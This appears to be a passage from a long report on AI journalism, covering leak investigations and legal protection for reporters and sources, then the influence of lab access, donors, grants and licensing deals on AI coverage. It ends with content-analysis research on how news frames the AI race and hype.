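Investigators can also ask a company for metadata without touching the reporter's phone. On 8 and 9 July 2026 the New York Times reported that security concerns had kept President Trump from flying home from Turkey on his new Air Force One, a gift from Qatar. On 10 July the Justice Department began subpoenaing phone companies for the call and text logs of accounts it linked to five Times reporters. At least three of the numbers belonged to the reporters' relatives, and some of the demands covered records going back to 1 January, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *NY Times reporters’ phone records sought in secret DOJ subpoenas* (2026).

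Such logs would show which numbers a reporter had called or texted and when. They would not list Signal messages, which travel over the internet, so a source who used only Signal might not appear in them, but one ordinary call to arrange a meeting would be enough to give the source away.

The Justice Department also subpoenaed three of the reporters to testify before a grand jury about their sources. Encryption doesn't help there, because the reporter knows the source's name. Investigators also asked some White House officials to hand over their mobile phones, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *Trump’s DOJ says it will withdraw subpoenas targeting NY Times reporters* (Stelter and Giraldo, 2026). OpenAI used much the same method two months later.

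On 23 July Judge Arun Subramanian told prosecutors that subpoenas to reporters should be a last resort, and asked how subpoenas issued two days after publication could be one. He said he would cancel the subpoenas if the government did not, and it withdrew them, according to NPR's *Justice Dept. drops 'New York Times' subpoenas under pressure from judge* (2026). The Justice Department had asked the phone companies to hold off on providing the logs, so it may never have received them. It said its investigation would continue, and it could issue the subpoenas again.

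In a separate leak case, the government obtained an order for LinkedIn to hand over 18 months of metadata on a group of journalists at an unnamed news organisation. LinkedIn challenged the order, and on 10 November 2026 a federal appeals court ruled unanimously that it was far too broad, because it would reveal sources who had nothing to do with the investigation. The journalists had published nearly 1,000 stories in those 18 months, and fewer than 5% of them appeared related to the leak, according to TheWrap's *Appeals Court Rebukes Trump DOJ Over Demand for Journalists' LinkedIn Records*.

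However, the appeals court told the lower court to narrow the order, not cancel it, so the government may still get some of the records. The president of the Reporters Committee predicted, in *Federal appeals court blocks broad demand for journalist records in leak investigation* (2026), that the ruling would become one of the leading opinions on the subject. The ruling also matters for AI reporting, because LinkedIn is an obvious place to look for people who have just left a lab. A reporter who first contacts a source there creates a record on LinkedIn's servers, even if the conversation then moves to Signal.

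### What American law protects

Reporter's privilege is a legal protection that lets reporters refuse to identify sources or hand over their material, though its strength varies. In the United States, the Supreme Court limited it in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), ruling five to four that the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the press does not excuse a reporter from answering a grand jury's questions about a crime. But the majority also wrote that officials could not harass the press to disrupt its relationships with sources. Justice Lewis Powell, who cast the fifth vote, added that courts should weigh press freedom against the need for testimony case by case.

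Many lower courts have relied on Powell's opinion to recognize a limited privilege. The federal appeals court that covers Virginia asks whether the information is relevant, whether investigators could get it another way, and whether the need for it is compelling. The privilege is weakest in criminal cases. In 2013 the same court ruled that James Risen, a New York Times reporter, had to testify in the trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer. Prosecutors eventually decided not to make Risen name his source. A jury convicted Sterling anyway in 2015, largely on records of calls and emails between the two men.

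Congress passed the Privacy Protection Act of 1980 after the Supreme Court upheld a police search of a student newspaper's office for photographs. The act generally bars government officers from searching for or seizing the notes, drafts and other materials of anyone preparing to publish, including people who aren't professional journalists. Investigators should normally use a subpoena, which gives the reporter time to object. They may still search if they have good grounds to suspect the reporter of the crime in question, or if someone's life is at risk. They may also search for documents other than the reporter's own work to prevent those documents from being destroyed.

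The government's application to search Natanson's home did not mention this law. Porter admitted he had not known of it, and wrote that he might well have refused the warrant if prosecutors had told him. But he thought the disappearing messages, which put evidence at risk, were relevant to the act's exceptions. The act eventually protected Natanson, but only after the FBI had taken everything.

Most states have shield laws, which protect reporters who refuse to name their sources. California's is in its constitution and prevents courts from holding reporters in contempt for refusing. These laws do not bind federal prosecutors. Congress has considered a federal shield law, the PRESS Act, but has not passed it. Reporters therefore depend heavily on the Justice Department's rules, which a new administration can rewrite, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) pointed out when one did.

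From 2022 those rules largely prohibited prosecutors from using subpoenas, court orders or warrants to uncover a journalist's sources, with rare exceptions such as a risk to life, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Justice Reverses Course on Media Policy*. In May 2025 the Justice Department dropped that prohibition, arguing that it had hindered the protection of classified and other sensitive information. The department's new *Policy Regarding Obtaining Information* (2025) allows such measures if the Attorney General approves them. Investigators should first make all reasonable attempts to get the information elsewhere, keep their demands narrow and usually warn the reporter. A prosecutor who skips the approval may face discipline, but eCFR's *Policy regarding obtaining information* gives reporters no right to enforce the rules. Subramanian still cited the policy against the government,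 along with binding precedent.

### Why the law does not stop an employer

None of these protections would have prevented OpenAI from questioning its own researchers. The First Amendment restrains the government, the Privacy Protection Act applies to a "government officer or employee", and the Justice Department's rules apply to its own staff. Shield laws do work against private companies, but only by protecting a reporter from a court order, so they do not protect a source from her manager.

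A lab can also investigate without going to court. It owns the laptops, email accounts and Slack messages, and it can ask an employee for her personal phone. Section 980 of California's Labor Code restricts such requests by barring employers from demanding access to an employee's personal accounts, including text and instant messages. But it makes an exception for content that an employer reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct, and a company would describe a leak inquiry as one. The employee can still refuse, though she may lose her job, since most private-sector employees in California have no guarantee of continued employment.

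The law can also protect a source when a company seeks evidence from the reporter. In 2004 Apple sued unnamed people for leaking its plans for a music accessory, and subpoenaed the email provider of a website that had published the plans. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California appeals court blocked the subpoena. It held that the state's shield law covered online news sites and that federal law barred the provider from handing over the emails. It also thought Apple had not done enough to find the leaker by other means, such as questioning its own employees under oath. Reporter's privilege can therefore leave a source more exposed at work, because it gives a company another reason to investigate its staff.

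A company can also report a leak to the police as a theft. In 2010 Gizmodo, a technology site, published pictures of a lost iPhone prototype. California police broke down the door of one of its editors, Jason Chen, and took his computers. Prosecutors later withdrew the warrant and returned the computers. Stealing trade secrets is also a federal crime, so an AI lab could ask the FBI for help. The Privacy Protection Act would give the reporter some protection from a search, but would not protect the engineer who leaked the information.

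### Are disappearing messages destroying evidence?

Others besides OpenAI have been suspicious of disappearing messages, with good reason. American companies must preserve relevant messages when they expect a lawsuit. In 2023 a federal judge criticised Google for letting employees' chats be deleted automatically while the games company Epic was suing it. An employer that could face the same criticism has a legitimate reason to want work conversations on systems it controls.

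Deletion can weaken safety oversight too. Korbak was helping METR, an outside organisation, investigate a serious incident. If OpenAI and METR later disagreed about what he had told METR's investigators, the messages might be the best evidence, but the deleted ones would be unavailable. People who want labs to keep honest records of their failures cannot consistently treat those conversations as purely private.

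Korbak answers that disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. They limit what a thief or a foreign intelligence service can learn from a stolen phone, and hackers had broken into OpenAI employees' accounts that July. Turning on a timer in advance also differs from deleting messages after learning of an investigation, because the timer removes harmless and incriminating messages alike, and the user may have forgotten it was on.

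The more innocent people use disappearing messages, the less suspicious the setting should look. Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that an employee is the leaker, and that 80% of leakers use disappearing messages. If 60% of innocent colleagues use them too, seeing the timer should raise the probability only to about 13%. If only 10% of innocent colleagues do, it should rise to about 47%. These figures are invented, and Korbak offered no data for his claim. But if he is roughly right about how common the practice is among safety researchers, the timer was very weak evidence of a leak.

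It could still have breached policy, depending largely on how clear OpenAI's rules were. The company says they were clear and that it had not approved Signal. Korbak wants explicit rules on how staff may talk to auditors. Anthropic's agreement with METR goes some way towards this. Under it, METR's staff get access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic's staff are told they should share information, except in certain categories such as model architectures. With rules like these, a lab could reasonably require staff to use a channel that keeps records when they talk to auditors.

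That solution would not work for a confidential source. An engineer who tells a reporter about a shortened safety test cannot use a channel her employer can read, and a permanent copy of the conversation would keep her at risk. The reporter may still need some record in case the lab disputes the story or sues. Leaving the source's name out of the notes reduces the risk, but may not remove it if the details point to only one person.

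## Whether AI reporters are independent of money and access

A newsroom can carefully check a damaging story about a lab and still drop it for fear of losing an interview or a grant. Editorial independence means that reporters and editors decide what to cover and publish, without control by anyone who pays them, owns the newsroom or gives them information.

A magazine can campaign for strict AI laws and still be independent, provided its own editors chose that position. If a company dictates what a reporter can ask, the resulting product report is not independent, however neutral it sounds. An independent outlet can also have a funder, since somebody has to pay for journalism, and even subscribers can cancel when they dislike a story.

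AI reporters may depend on labs for access, on philanthropists for salaries and grants, on AI companies for grants and licensing fees, and on whoever owns their outlet. The same questions apply to every funder: who chooses and edits the stories, whether readers know who paid, and whether the outlet publishes unfavourable stories about the funder.

### Access as leverage

Access means the interviews, briefings and early product information that a company can grant or withhold. Under an embargo, reporters receive information early and promise not to publish it before an agreed time. For example, a lab might let ten reporters of its choosing try a new model for a week if they all hold their reviews until ten o'clock on Tuesday. The reporters can test the model without worrying that a rival will publish first, and the lab gets ten articles on the same morning. Companies can also offer one outlet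 an exclusive, or an interview with the chief executive that other outlets want.

Even if a lab doesn't demand friendly coverage in return for access, a reporter who hopes for another briefing next month has a reason to skip the hardest question, and readers won't know that she skipped it.

Reporters who criticise an AI lab can lose access to it, as Karen Hao did with OpenAI. In August 2019 the company let Hao, then at MIT Technology Review, spend three days at its office. Her profile, published in February 2020, described an organisation whose secrecy and competitiveness conflicted with its public ideals. Hao writes in *Empire of AI* that Altman told employees by email that the article was "clearly bad", and that the leak of internal documents bothered him most. OpenAI did not speak to her again for three years.

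OpenAI could deny Hao access to its executives and unreleased products and withhold its side of the story, but she still interviewed about 90 current and former employees for her book without the company's cooperation. Losing access would probably hurt a product reviewer or podcast host more, because their work depends largely on the products and interviews companies offer. Companies that refuse to talk also lose a chance to influence the story. Altman, for example, persuaded Ronan Farrow to leave out some material before publication.

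Newsrooms have some leverage if they act together. In 2017 Disney barred Los Angeles Times critics from advance screenings after the paper investigated its business dealings in Anaheim. Critics at several other outlets refused to attend Disney's screenings, and the company gave in within days. AI reporters would find such a boycott harder, since an outlet that kept cooperating with a lab could get the exclusive.

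### The Tarbell Center

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, founded in 2022, pays reporters to work in other organisations' newsrooms. Semafor lists Bloomberg, Time, The Verge, the Los Angeles Times and NBC News among the outlets that host Tarbell's fellows, most of whom are early in their careers. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. By autumn 2026 it had 24, according to *Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?*, published by amuse on X, a partisan newsletter hostile to Tarbell. Most of the posts that year paid $60,000 to $80,000.

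Tarbell's biggest donors worry about the dangers of AI. The largest is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has long supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists fear an AI catastrophe. Coefficient awarded Tarbell $23.1 million between 2023 and February 2026, according to amuse on X. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave between $100,000 and $1 million.

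Some donors also have a financial stake in AI labs. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, whose Survival and Flourishing Fund supports Tarbell, were both early investors in Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tuna moved an Anthropic stake worth an estimated $500 million into a non-profit in 2025. Tarbell refuses donations from frontier labs but accepts them from people who own part of one.

### OpenAI's complaint to NBC

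In October 2025 NBC News published *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*, an article by a Tarbell fellow about OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics. OpenAI complained privately to NBC that one of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, helped fund Tarbell, the organisation that paid the reporter. NBC then added a note to the article disclosing the connection.

OpenAI was right that readers should have known who paid for the reporting. But according to Semafor, which revealed the complaint that December, the company objected only to the funding. The funding gave readers a reason to check the story, but nobody disputed that the subpoenas existed.

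Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that a "strict firewall" separates its funding from its fellows' work and that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". He accused OpenAI of attacking independent reporting because the company could not answer the findings. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and The Verge's parent company told Semafor that fellows answer to the newsroom's editors, though none of them would discuss it on the record. Coefficient said it was not involved in coverage decisions. Its spokeswoman, Naina Bajekal, was previously executive editor of Time, one of the newsrooms that hosted fellows.

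### The critics' case

Critics argue that Tarbell's donors are buying coverage of their own concerns. The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most common topics. It did not compare these articles with other AI reporters' work, so the review cannot show that the fellowship affected their coverage. The topics it listed include deepfakes, cheating and data centres' energy use, which newsrooms without fellows cover too. The Examiner also notes that negative headlines attract more readers, which gives editors a reason to run such stories whoever pays the reporter.

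A newer accusation concerns coverage of Nvidia. In late October 2026 the New York Times broke a national-security story about Nvidia, which led its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign. The board reinstated him after the Trump administration intervened, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Faces Capitol Hill*. On 9 November Shakeel Hashim, who edits Tarbell's publication, Transformer, called on Huang to resign, and the next day four Tarbell fellows published articles about the affair in four outlets. amuse on X calls this a campaign and points out that Anthropic, in which Tarbell's donors have invested, has fought Nvidia over chip exports to China.

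The timing is weak evidence of coordination. Two dozen AI reporters would likely write about one of the year's biggest AI stories anyway. The four articles also had different subjects, from the chip war to the identity of one of the people involved, and only Hashim's piece is described as demanding a resignation. No Tarbell fellow had a byline on the Times story that started the coverage.

Critics have a stronger case when they say that a donor can influence coverage without interfering in any article. NBC took on its Tarbell fellow a month before it announced major layoffs. When a newsroom is cutting staff, a reporter who covers AI at no cost to the newsroom may change which subjects it can still afford to cover. Tarbell also gives grants for individual stories, which applicants choose within subjects Tarbell has set. Its list of six priorities for 2026 began with accountability reporting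 on frontier AI companies, according to Roush (2026) in *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*.

amuse on X also reports that Tarbell's grant criteria count "catalyzing policy change" as a measure of success, and concludes that it is a lobbying operation. That goes too far, because investigative non-profits often judge their work by the reforms it brings about. But a donor who wants a particular reform does have a reason to prefer reporters who are likely to find evidence for it. Tarbell says it chooses people on merit and not ideology.

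Disclosure has been patchy. In *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters*, Briceno (August 2026) accused Time and The Verge of not telling readers about the funding. By November The Verge was identifying at least one reporter as a senior Tarbell fellow. Most readers have never heard of Tarbell, though, so they can't tell from its name who its donors are.

Semafor took on a Tarbell fellow in 2025 and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Its media editor, Max Tani, credited Tarbell fellows with scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic, but advised editors to think twice about hosting reporters paid by a group with a point of view. An expert on the ethics of non-profit media declined to comment to Tani on the arrangement because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

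Other funders also have views. The Ford Foundation gave the Pulitzer Center $525,000 to train 1,000 journalists, with the stated aim of refocusing policy debate on "real-world stories rather than hypothetical scenarios". Effective altruists could fairly see that as a grant against their own concerns. Hao, with whom OpenAI had stopped cooperating because of her reporting on the company, helped design the training. Anyone who thinks donors' views taint Tarbell's fellows should be equally suspicious of this programme unless they can explain the difference.

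### Tarbell's $10 million fund

In October 2026 the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism moved from paying individual reporters to funding whole newsrooms and shows. Tani (2026) reports in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that it pledged to spend $10 million by the end of 2027. An earlier fundraising page from the center had proposed a $500,000 pilot for 2026.

The first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast by the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton that NPR distributes. NPR separately received $250,000 for its Power and Influence desk. Later grants will mostly be between $50,000 and $500,000, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Crosson described one firewall between the donors and Tarbell and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms. Tarbell names donors who give more than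 $10,000 and asks its partners to disclose its support. Roose said that Tarbell had not interfered when it worked with Newton's newsletter, Platformer.

The second firewall normally depends on the host newsroom's editors, who stand between Tarbell and the reader. *Machine Gods* doesn't have that protection from NPR. Its hosts, Roose and Newton, own and produce the show, and NPR's editors review only the excerpts that air on its radio news programmes, according to NHPR's *'Machine Gods,' NPR's new podcast about AI, is a unique business deal* (2026), a column by NPR's public editor, Kelly McBride.

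The show has other connections to the industry besides Tarbell. Its sponsors include Lovable, which makes an AI tool for building apps, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice for a world with AI. The hosts read the advertisements because sponsors pay more for that. Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, which McBride considers the hosts' biggest conflict of interest, though she thinks they disclose enough for listeners to judge their conflicts. Her column covers the sponsors in detail but does not mention the Tarbell grant, which is larger than many newsrooms' entire AI budget.

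### OpenAI's grants to newsrooms

OpenAI funds journalism too. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Richard Tofel (2026) puts its cash gifts to US newsrooms over the last few years at $25 million, many times what Microsoft or Google has given. That is close to Coefficient's total for Tarbell. Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative non-profit ProPublica, discloses that he occasionally consults for two organisations that pass on OpenAI's money, the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute.

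Most of this money pays for technology, not reporting on AI. Lenfest's programme places AI engineers in newsrooms for two years. OpenAI and Microsoft each gave $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in credits for their products to its first round, according to Nieman Lab (2024). In September 2026 OpenAI alone added $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits, according to *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The American Journalism Project has also announced a renewed partnership with OpenAI worth more than $5 million.

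These grants affect coverage less directly than Tarbell's, because an engineer who builds a search tool for a newspaper's archive doesn't choose its stories. But they can still make a newsroom reliant on a company it covers. The Philadelphia Inquirer recently processed more than 270,000 archive images at about five cents each, or roughly $13,500 in total. Its technology chief said he would much rather use OpenAI's credits than his own money. If an editor would hesitate to lose even that amount, the newspaper is poorly placed to publish stories the donor dislikes.

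Tofel thinks newsrooms can take the money, though he regards OpenAI's giving as marketing that may also be meant to discourage regulation. He advises them to name OpenAI when it has paid for a tool, not just the intermediary that passed on the money, and to spend correspondingly more on scrutinising AI companies. He also warns that the money will probably stop one day, as Facebook's did.

Tofel worries much less about rich individuals whose fortunes come from AI, because there will be many of them with different motives. That is reasonable for journalism as a whole, but less so for an organisation such as Tarbell. One donor has given it $23.1 million, so it would risk more by offending that donor than a newsroom with ten small funders would by offending one of them.

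OpenAI sometimes pays for reporting directly. It funded Axios's expansion into four more cities under a three-year deal that lets ChatGPT answer questions using Axios's articles, according to Engadget's *Axios partners with OpenAI, forgetting the scorpion stung the frog*. The local newsletters will rarely need to cover OpenAI, but Axios's national reporters cover it constantly.

### Licensing deals and lawsuits

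A licensing deal lets an AI company use a publisher's articles to train models or answer users' questions, in return for money and sometimes technology. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI has deals with publishers including The Atlantic, The Guardian, Vox Media, Axel Springer and News Corp. In October 2026 Google signed up more than 400 publications for a pilot programme, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Who wins, who sues, who pays the price*, which draws on a tracker of deals and disputes run by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism.

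Other publishers have sued AI companies, including The New York Times, which sued OpenAI in 2023. USA Today's parent company sued OpenAI in October 2026, seeking more than $250 million, and a group of Canadian news organisations sued Anthropic at about the same time. The Columbia Journalism Review notes that a publisher may sue one AI company, license its work to another and take a grant from a third. USA Today has also published work by a Tarbell fellow, so a reader could distrust its coverage of OpenAI because of either the lawsuit or Tarbell's donors.

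A lawsuit creates the opposite conflict of interest from a licence. A publisher with a licence gains if OpenAI prospers, while one that is suing gains if the public sees the company as a thief. When Mother Jones argued that OpenAI had taken tens of thousands of its articles without permission, it described its own lawsuit at length and called on readers to care about the result, so they knew they were getting one side. A news article about OpenAI's finances in the same magazine would need a disclosure, because readers would not expect the reporter's employer to be suing the company.

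News organisations with licensing deals have still published unfavourable stories about AI labs. News Corp owns The Wall Street Journal, which published the detailed account of Altman's dismissal and the story of the three researchers fired over their Signal chats. The Financial Times had already licensed its journalism to OpenAI when it published its story about the company's shortened safety tests. Outsiders can't tell whether the deals have prevented other such stories, because they don't see what editors turn down.

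### OpenAI buys a talk show

In April 2026 OpenAI went further and bought TBPN, a daily online talk show about technology and business. Its hosts, Jordi Hays and John Coogan, interview chief executives for more than three hours at a time. The Financial Times put the price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, according to TheWrap.

OpenAI promised TBPN editorial independence, including over its topics and guests. But it placed the show in its communications and marketing arm, and it is closing the show's advertising business, which was worth about $30 million and was the hosts' main source of income other than OpenAI. Even if OpenAI keeps its promise, the hosts' dependence on it could influence what they say.

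OpenAI's purchase of TBPN may not have reduced scrutiny of the industry much. Coogan said the show was "never in the scoop industry", and Hays said they would tell a company offering an exclusive to take it to a newspaper. Coogan had also co-founded Soylent, a food company in which Altman invested. TBPN was friendly to the industry before OpenAI owned it, and the promise of independence protects its freedom to stay friendly. That promise would mean more at an outlet that had investigated OpenAI before the sale.

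People with AI interests own newspapers as well as talk shows. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, bought The Washington Post in 2013, and Amazon has since become one of Anthropic's largest investors.

### Comparing the funders

| Arrangement | Who chooses the stories | Who edits them | Are readers told? | Unfavourable stories about the funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell fellowship | Fellow and newsroom, after Tarbell selects the fellow | Newsroom | Not always | Some on Anthropic, in which donors have invested |
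| Tarbell grant to *Machine Gods* | The hosts | The hosts | Tarbell asks for disclosure | Too early to tell |
| OpenAI money through Lenfest | Newsroom | Newsroom | Grants are public, but a tool's users may not know | No systematic evidence |
| OpenAI licensing deal | Newsroom | Newsroom | Often, in a note on the article | Yes, including major investigations |
| OpenAI's ownership of TBPN | The hosts, under OpenAI's promise | The hosts, inside OpenAI's marketing arm | The purchase is public | Unlikely, since the show does not investigate |

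No funder in the table openly claims the right to approve a story, but the outlets and reporters differ in how much they depend on their funders. A newspaper with a licensing deal usually has many other sources of income and an editor whose job does not depend on OpenAI, while TBPN has neither. Tarbell's fellows have outside editors, but the fellows need another job when the fellowship ends, and some of the jobs in this small field are at organisations that share Tarbell's donors.

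Disclosure is the easiest of these things to fix, but it only partly helps. It lets readers discount a story, but they still don't know how much to discount it or which stories never ran. Outside editors and a variety of funders do more to prevent the problem.

### What research on other industries shows

No published study appears to have measured whether grants, licences or advertising from AI companies change how newsrooms cover them. Research on other industries suggests that money can affect coverage.

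In a 2021 article, Graham Beattie, Ruben Durante and two colleagues reported that American newspapers gave less coverage to safety recalls by carmakers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. Competition from other newspapers reduced this bias, but competition from online platforms for advertising increased it, which is a bad sign for today's poorer newsrooms.

The effect varies by publication. In 2006 Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz reported that three personal-finance magazines were more likely to recommend the mutual funds of companies that advertised with them. They found no such pattern at the New York Times or The Wall Street Journal. Large newspapers with many advertisers may be harder to influence, and such newspapers produce much of the toughest reporting on AI labs.

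Owners' interests can also affect coverage. Martin Gilens and Craig Hertzman studied coverage of the 1996 Telecommunications Act, which let companies own more television stations. Newspapers whose owners stood to gain from the change covered it more favourably than those whose owners did not.

The evidence on philanthropy comes mainly from interviews. Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright studied foundation-funded international news and concluded in 2019 that foundations did not try to dictate content, but did nudge journalists towards longer, less news-driven work with a measurable effect on the world. Journalists can sincerely say that no donor ever interfered, even if their idea of a good story has moved closer to the donor's.

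Researchers could study AI licensing much as they studied the recalls. Suppose that after one group of outlets signed deals with OpenAI, the share of their articles about the company that were critical fell from 20% to 15%. If the share at similar outlets without deals fell from 20% to 18% over the same period, two of the five percentage points probably reflect a general change, and the deals might explain the other three. This comparison works only if coverage in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the deals. That is doubtful, because many of the outlets without deals are suing OpenAI, and a lawsuit may also affect coverage.

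## How news coverage portrays the AI race

Framing is the selection and wording that lead readers to understand an issue in a particular way. The race frame presents AI development as a contest between companies or countries. Even reporters who are independent of AI companies can cover the industry in a way that suits it. If they report only which lab is ahead, readers may never learn how any of the labs tested its models.

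### One launch, three stories

Suppose a lab called Larch releases a chatbot. It scores 81% on a coding test, three points more than the best model from a rival, Orion, and costs $20 a month. Larch spent nine days testing its safety, compared with 30 days for its previous model. A reporter who knows this could open the story in at least three ways.

| Frame | Opening sentence | What readers may ask next |
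|---|---|---|
| Contest | Larch overtook Orion on Tuesday with a chatbot that beat its rival's best by three points on a coding test. | How will Orion respond? |
| Product | Larch's new chatbot, on sale from Tuesday at $20 a month, can solve four out of five problems in a coding test. | Is it worth the money? |
| Safety question | Larch tested its new chatbot for danger for nine days, down from 30 for the last one. | Why did Larch cut the testing? |

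The choice among these three openings matters because many readers stop after a few lines and because the opening tends to determine which question the reporter goes on to answer. All three are accurate, and a long article could include every fact in them. Only the safety story starts with the reporter asking Larch to explain itself. The contest story could lead to the same question if the reporter found out that Larch had cut the testing to beat Orion to market.

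A reporter can say that a race exists without endorsing it. "Larch brought its launch forward after learning Orion's date, according to two employees" is a claim about Larch's conduct that evidence could support or refute. "Larch cannot afford to slow down" assumes that winning matters more than anything Larch might protect by slowing down. A headline such as "Larch takes the lead" falls in between, because it measures Larch's chatbot by its place in the race without suggesting that Larch should hurry.

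### What content analyses have found

In a content analysis, researchers classify a sample of articles by fixed rules and count the results. An early example, the Reuters Institute's 2018 study *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, covered eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. It found that nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives, from smartphones to sex robots. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to a given problem. Right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasised discrimination, bias and privacy.

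*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found a cautious tone in three American newspapers' coverage of AI. Three graduate students coded 208 articles about AI from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, covering July 2021 to June 2022. Few articles used hype rhetoric, such as comparing AI to the mastery of fire, and those that did usually limited it to a sentence or two connected to someone with a stake in the product. Disappointment that AI had fallen short of earlier promises was more common. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

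These newspapers were cautious but not hostile. Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. But the Journal, the most favourable of the three, supplied 100 of the 208 articles. If each newspaper counts equally, the gap narrows to about 42% versus 40%.

The tone also varied with the people quoted. Among articles that cited only people invested in the AI product under discussion, 71% mainly stressed benefits, compared with 12% of those that cited no such people. The sources may have influenced the reporters, but the subject probably also determined whom the reporters called. For example, reporters call the company about a launch and the victim's lawyer about a wrongful arrest.

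Cautious coverage can also be wrong. Some articles in the sample, which ended five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, predicted small, gradual changes. The few that mentioned artificial general intelligence tended to criticise the idea as unrealistic.

João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen analysed how journalists wrote about AI in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they rejected the common claim that journalists had systematically hyped AI. They found that the coverage repeatedly treated AI's impact as unavoidable, though nobody could say what form it would take, and often compared AI with nuclear weapons and climate change.

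Magalhães thinks the assumption that AI's spread is inevitable served the big technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who want to resist AI. Whether this criticism is fair depends partly on whether resistance could have worked, and Magalhães accepts that the companies have the power to make AI hard to avoid. But a reporter who thinks AI's spread is very likely can say so without calling it inevitable. The distinction matters for accountability because people don't have to justify their decisions if they had no alternative.

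*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), presented at the AI ethics conference AIES, examines which AI harms the news covers. The researchers used GPT-4o to identify and categorize the harms in 12,385 articles from six countries, covering January 2022 to October 2024. Social, economic and environmental harms were the most common category in the United States, where 37% of articles mentioned them, and in South Africa, where 45% did. Deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, was the most common in Britain (38%) and Australia (39%). The failures and limitations of AI systems, a category that includes dangerous capabilities, appeared in 20% of the American articles.

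Right-wing and left-wing American outlets could make very different complaints within the same category. On discrimination, right-wing outlets wrote about chatbots biased against conservatives, while left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down people of colour. On AI safety, right-wing outlets concentrated on AI that might escape control or wipe out humanity, while left-wing outlets concentrated on guardrails that break easily.

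Allaham and colleagues can't show whether coverage is gloomy overall, because they kept only articles that mentioned a harm. They also had to leave out paywalled articles, which include much of the toughest reporting on the labs.

The best evidence on whom reporters quote is Barakat (2024), *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, which analysed a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024. It found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry, while only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil-society organisations. The newspaper tended to call industry insiders "experts" and present outsiders as sceptics. It also cast some actors as heroes and others as villains, as in Anthropic against OpenAI or the United States against China, but Barakat does not report how many articles did so or how many were in the sample.

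Coverage can quote industry heavily without being soft, since a reporter who asks a chief executive hard questions will quote the answers. One of the articles that Barakat criticises was sceptical about the race. It said that technology leaders were capitalising on anti-China feeling in Washington, and that academics and civil-society groups feared this would hurt efforts to regulate AI. Barakat objects that the article did not name these critics.

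### Why the studies disagree about hype

Rasmus Nielsen, a former director of the Reuters Institute, thinks the research as a whole shows that news coverage feeds hype. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, he cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage with an economic focus. Many people in the industry instead complain of relentless negativity about killer robots. The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt describes an "AI panic", in which journalists favour claims about extinction over harms that are already happening.

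Researchers disagree about hype partly because they define it differently. Nielsen says reporters contribute to hype when they take the industry's claims at face value. Vicsek and colleagues count coverage as hype only if the language is extremely enthusiastic and the amount of coverage rises. They leave out what some researchers call "doomsday hype", which combines very high expectations of AI with predictions of catastrophe, though they suggest future work should include it. An article predicting that AI will soon kill everyone is therefore hype by one definition and not by another. Some people would also object to calling it hype if the prediction is reasonable.

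The researchers also counted different things. Suppose an article about Larch's launch quotes only Larch's staff, describes the chatbot as useful but unreliable, and warns that it could put programmers out of work. The Reuters Institute would count it as being about an industry product. Barakat would record that everyone quoted worked in commercial technology. Vicsek and colleagues would find no hype rhetoric and might well conclude that costs outweighed benefits, and Allaham and colleagues would record an economic harm. All four would be right, and the studies' actual results are mostly compatible. Even in the cautious American sample, about three-quarters of the articles cited someone from a company.

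Published percentages about the sources in AI coverage measure different things. According to the Reuters Institute's press release, a third of British articles were based on industry sources, while Nielsen says a third of the sources came from industry. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 67% at The New York Times, which is a share of the people quoted.

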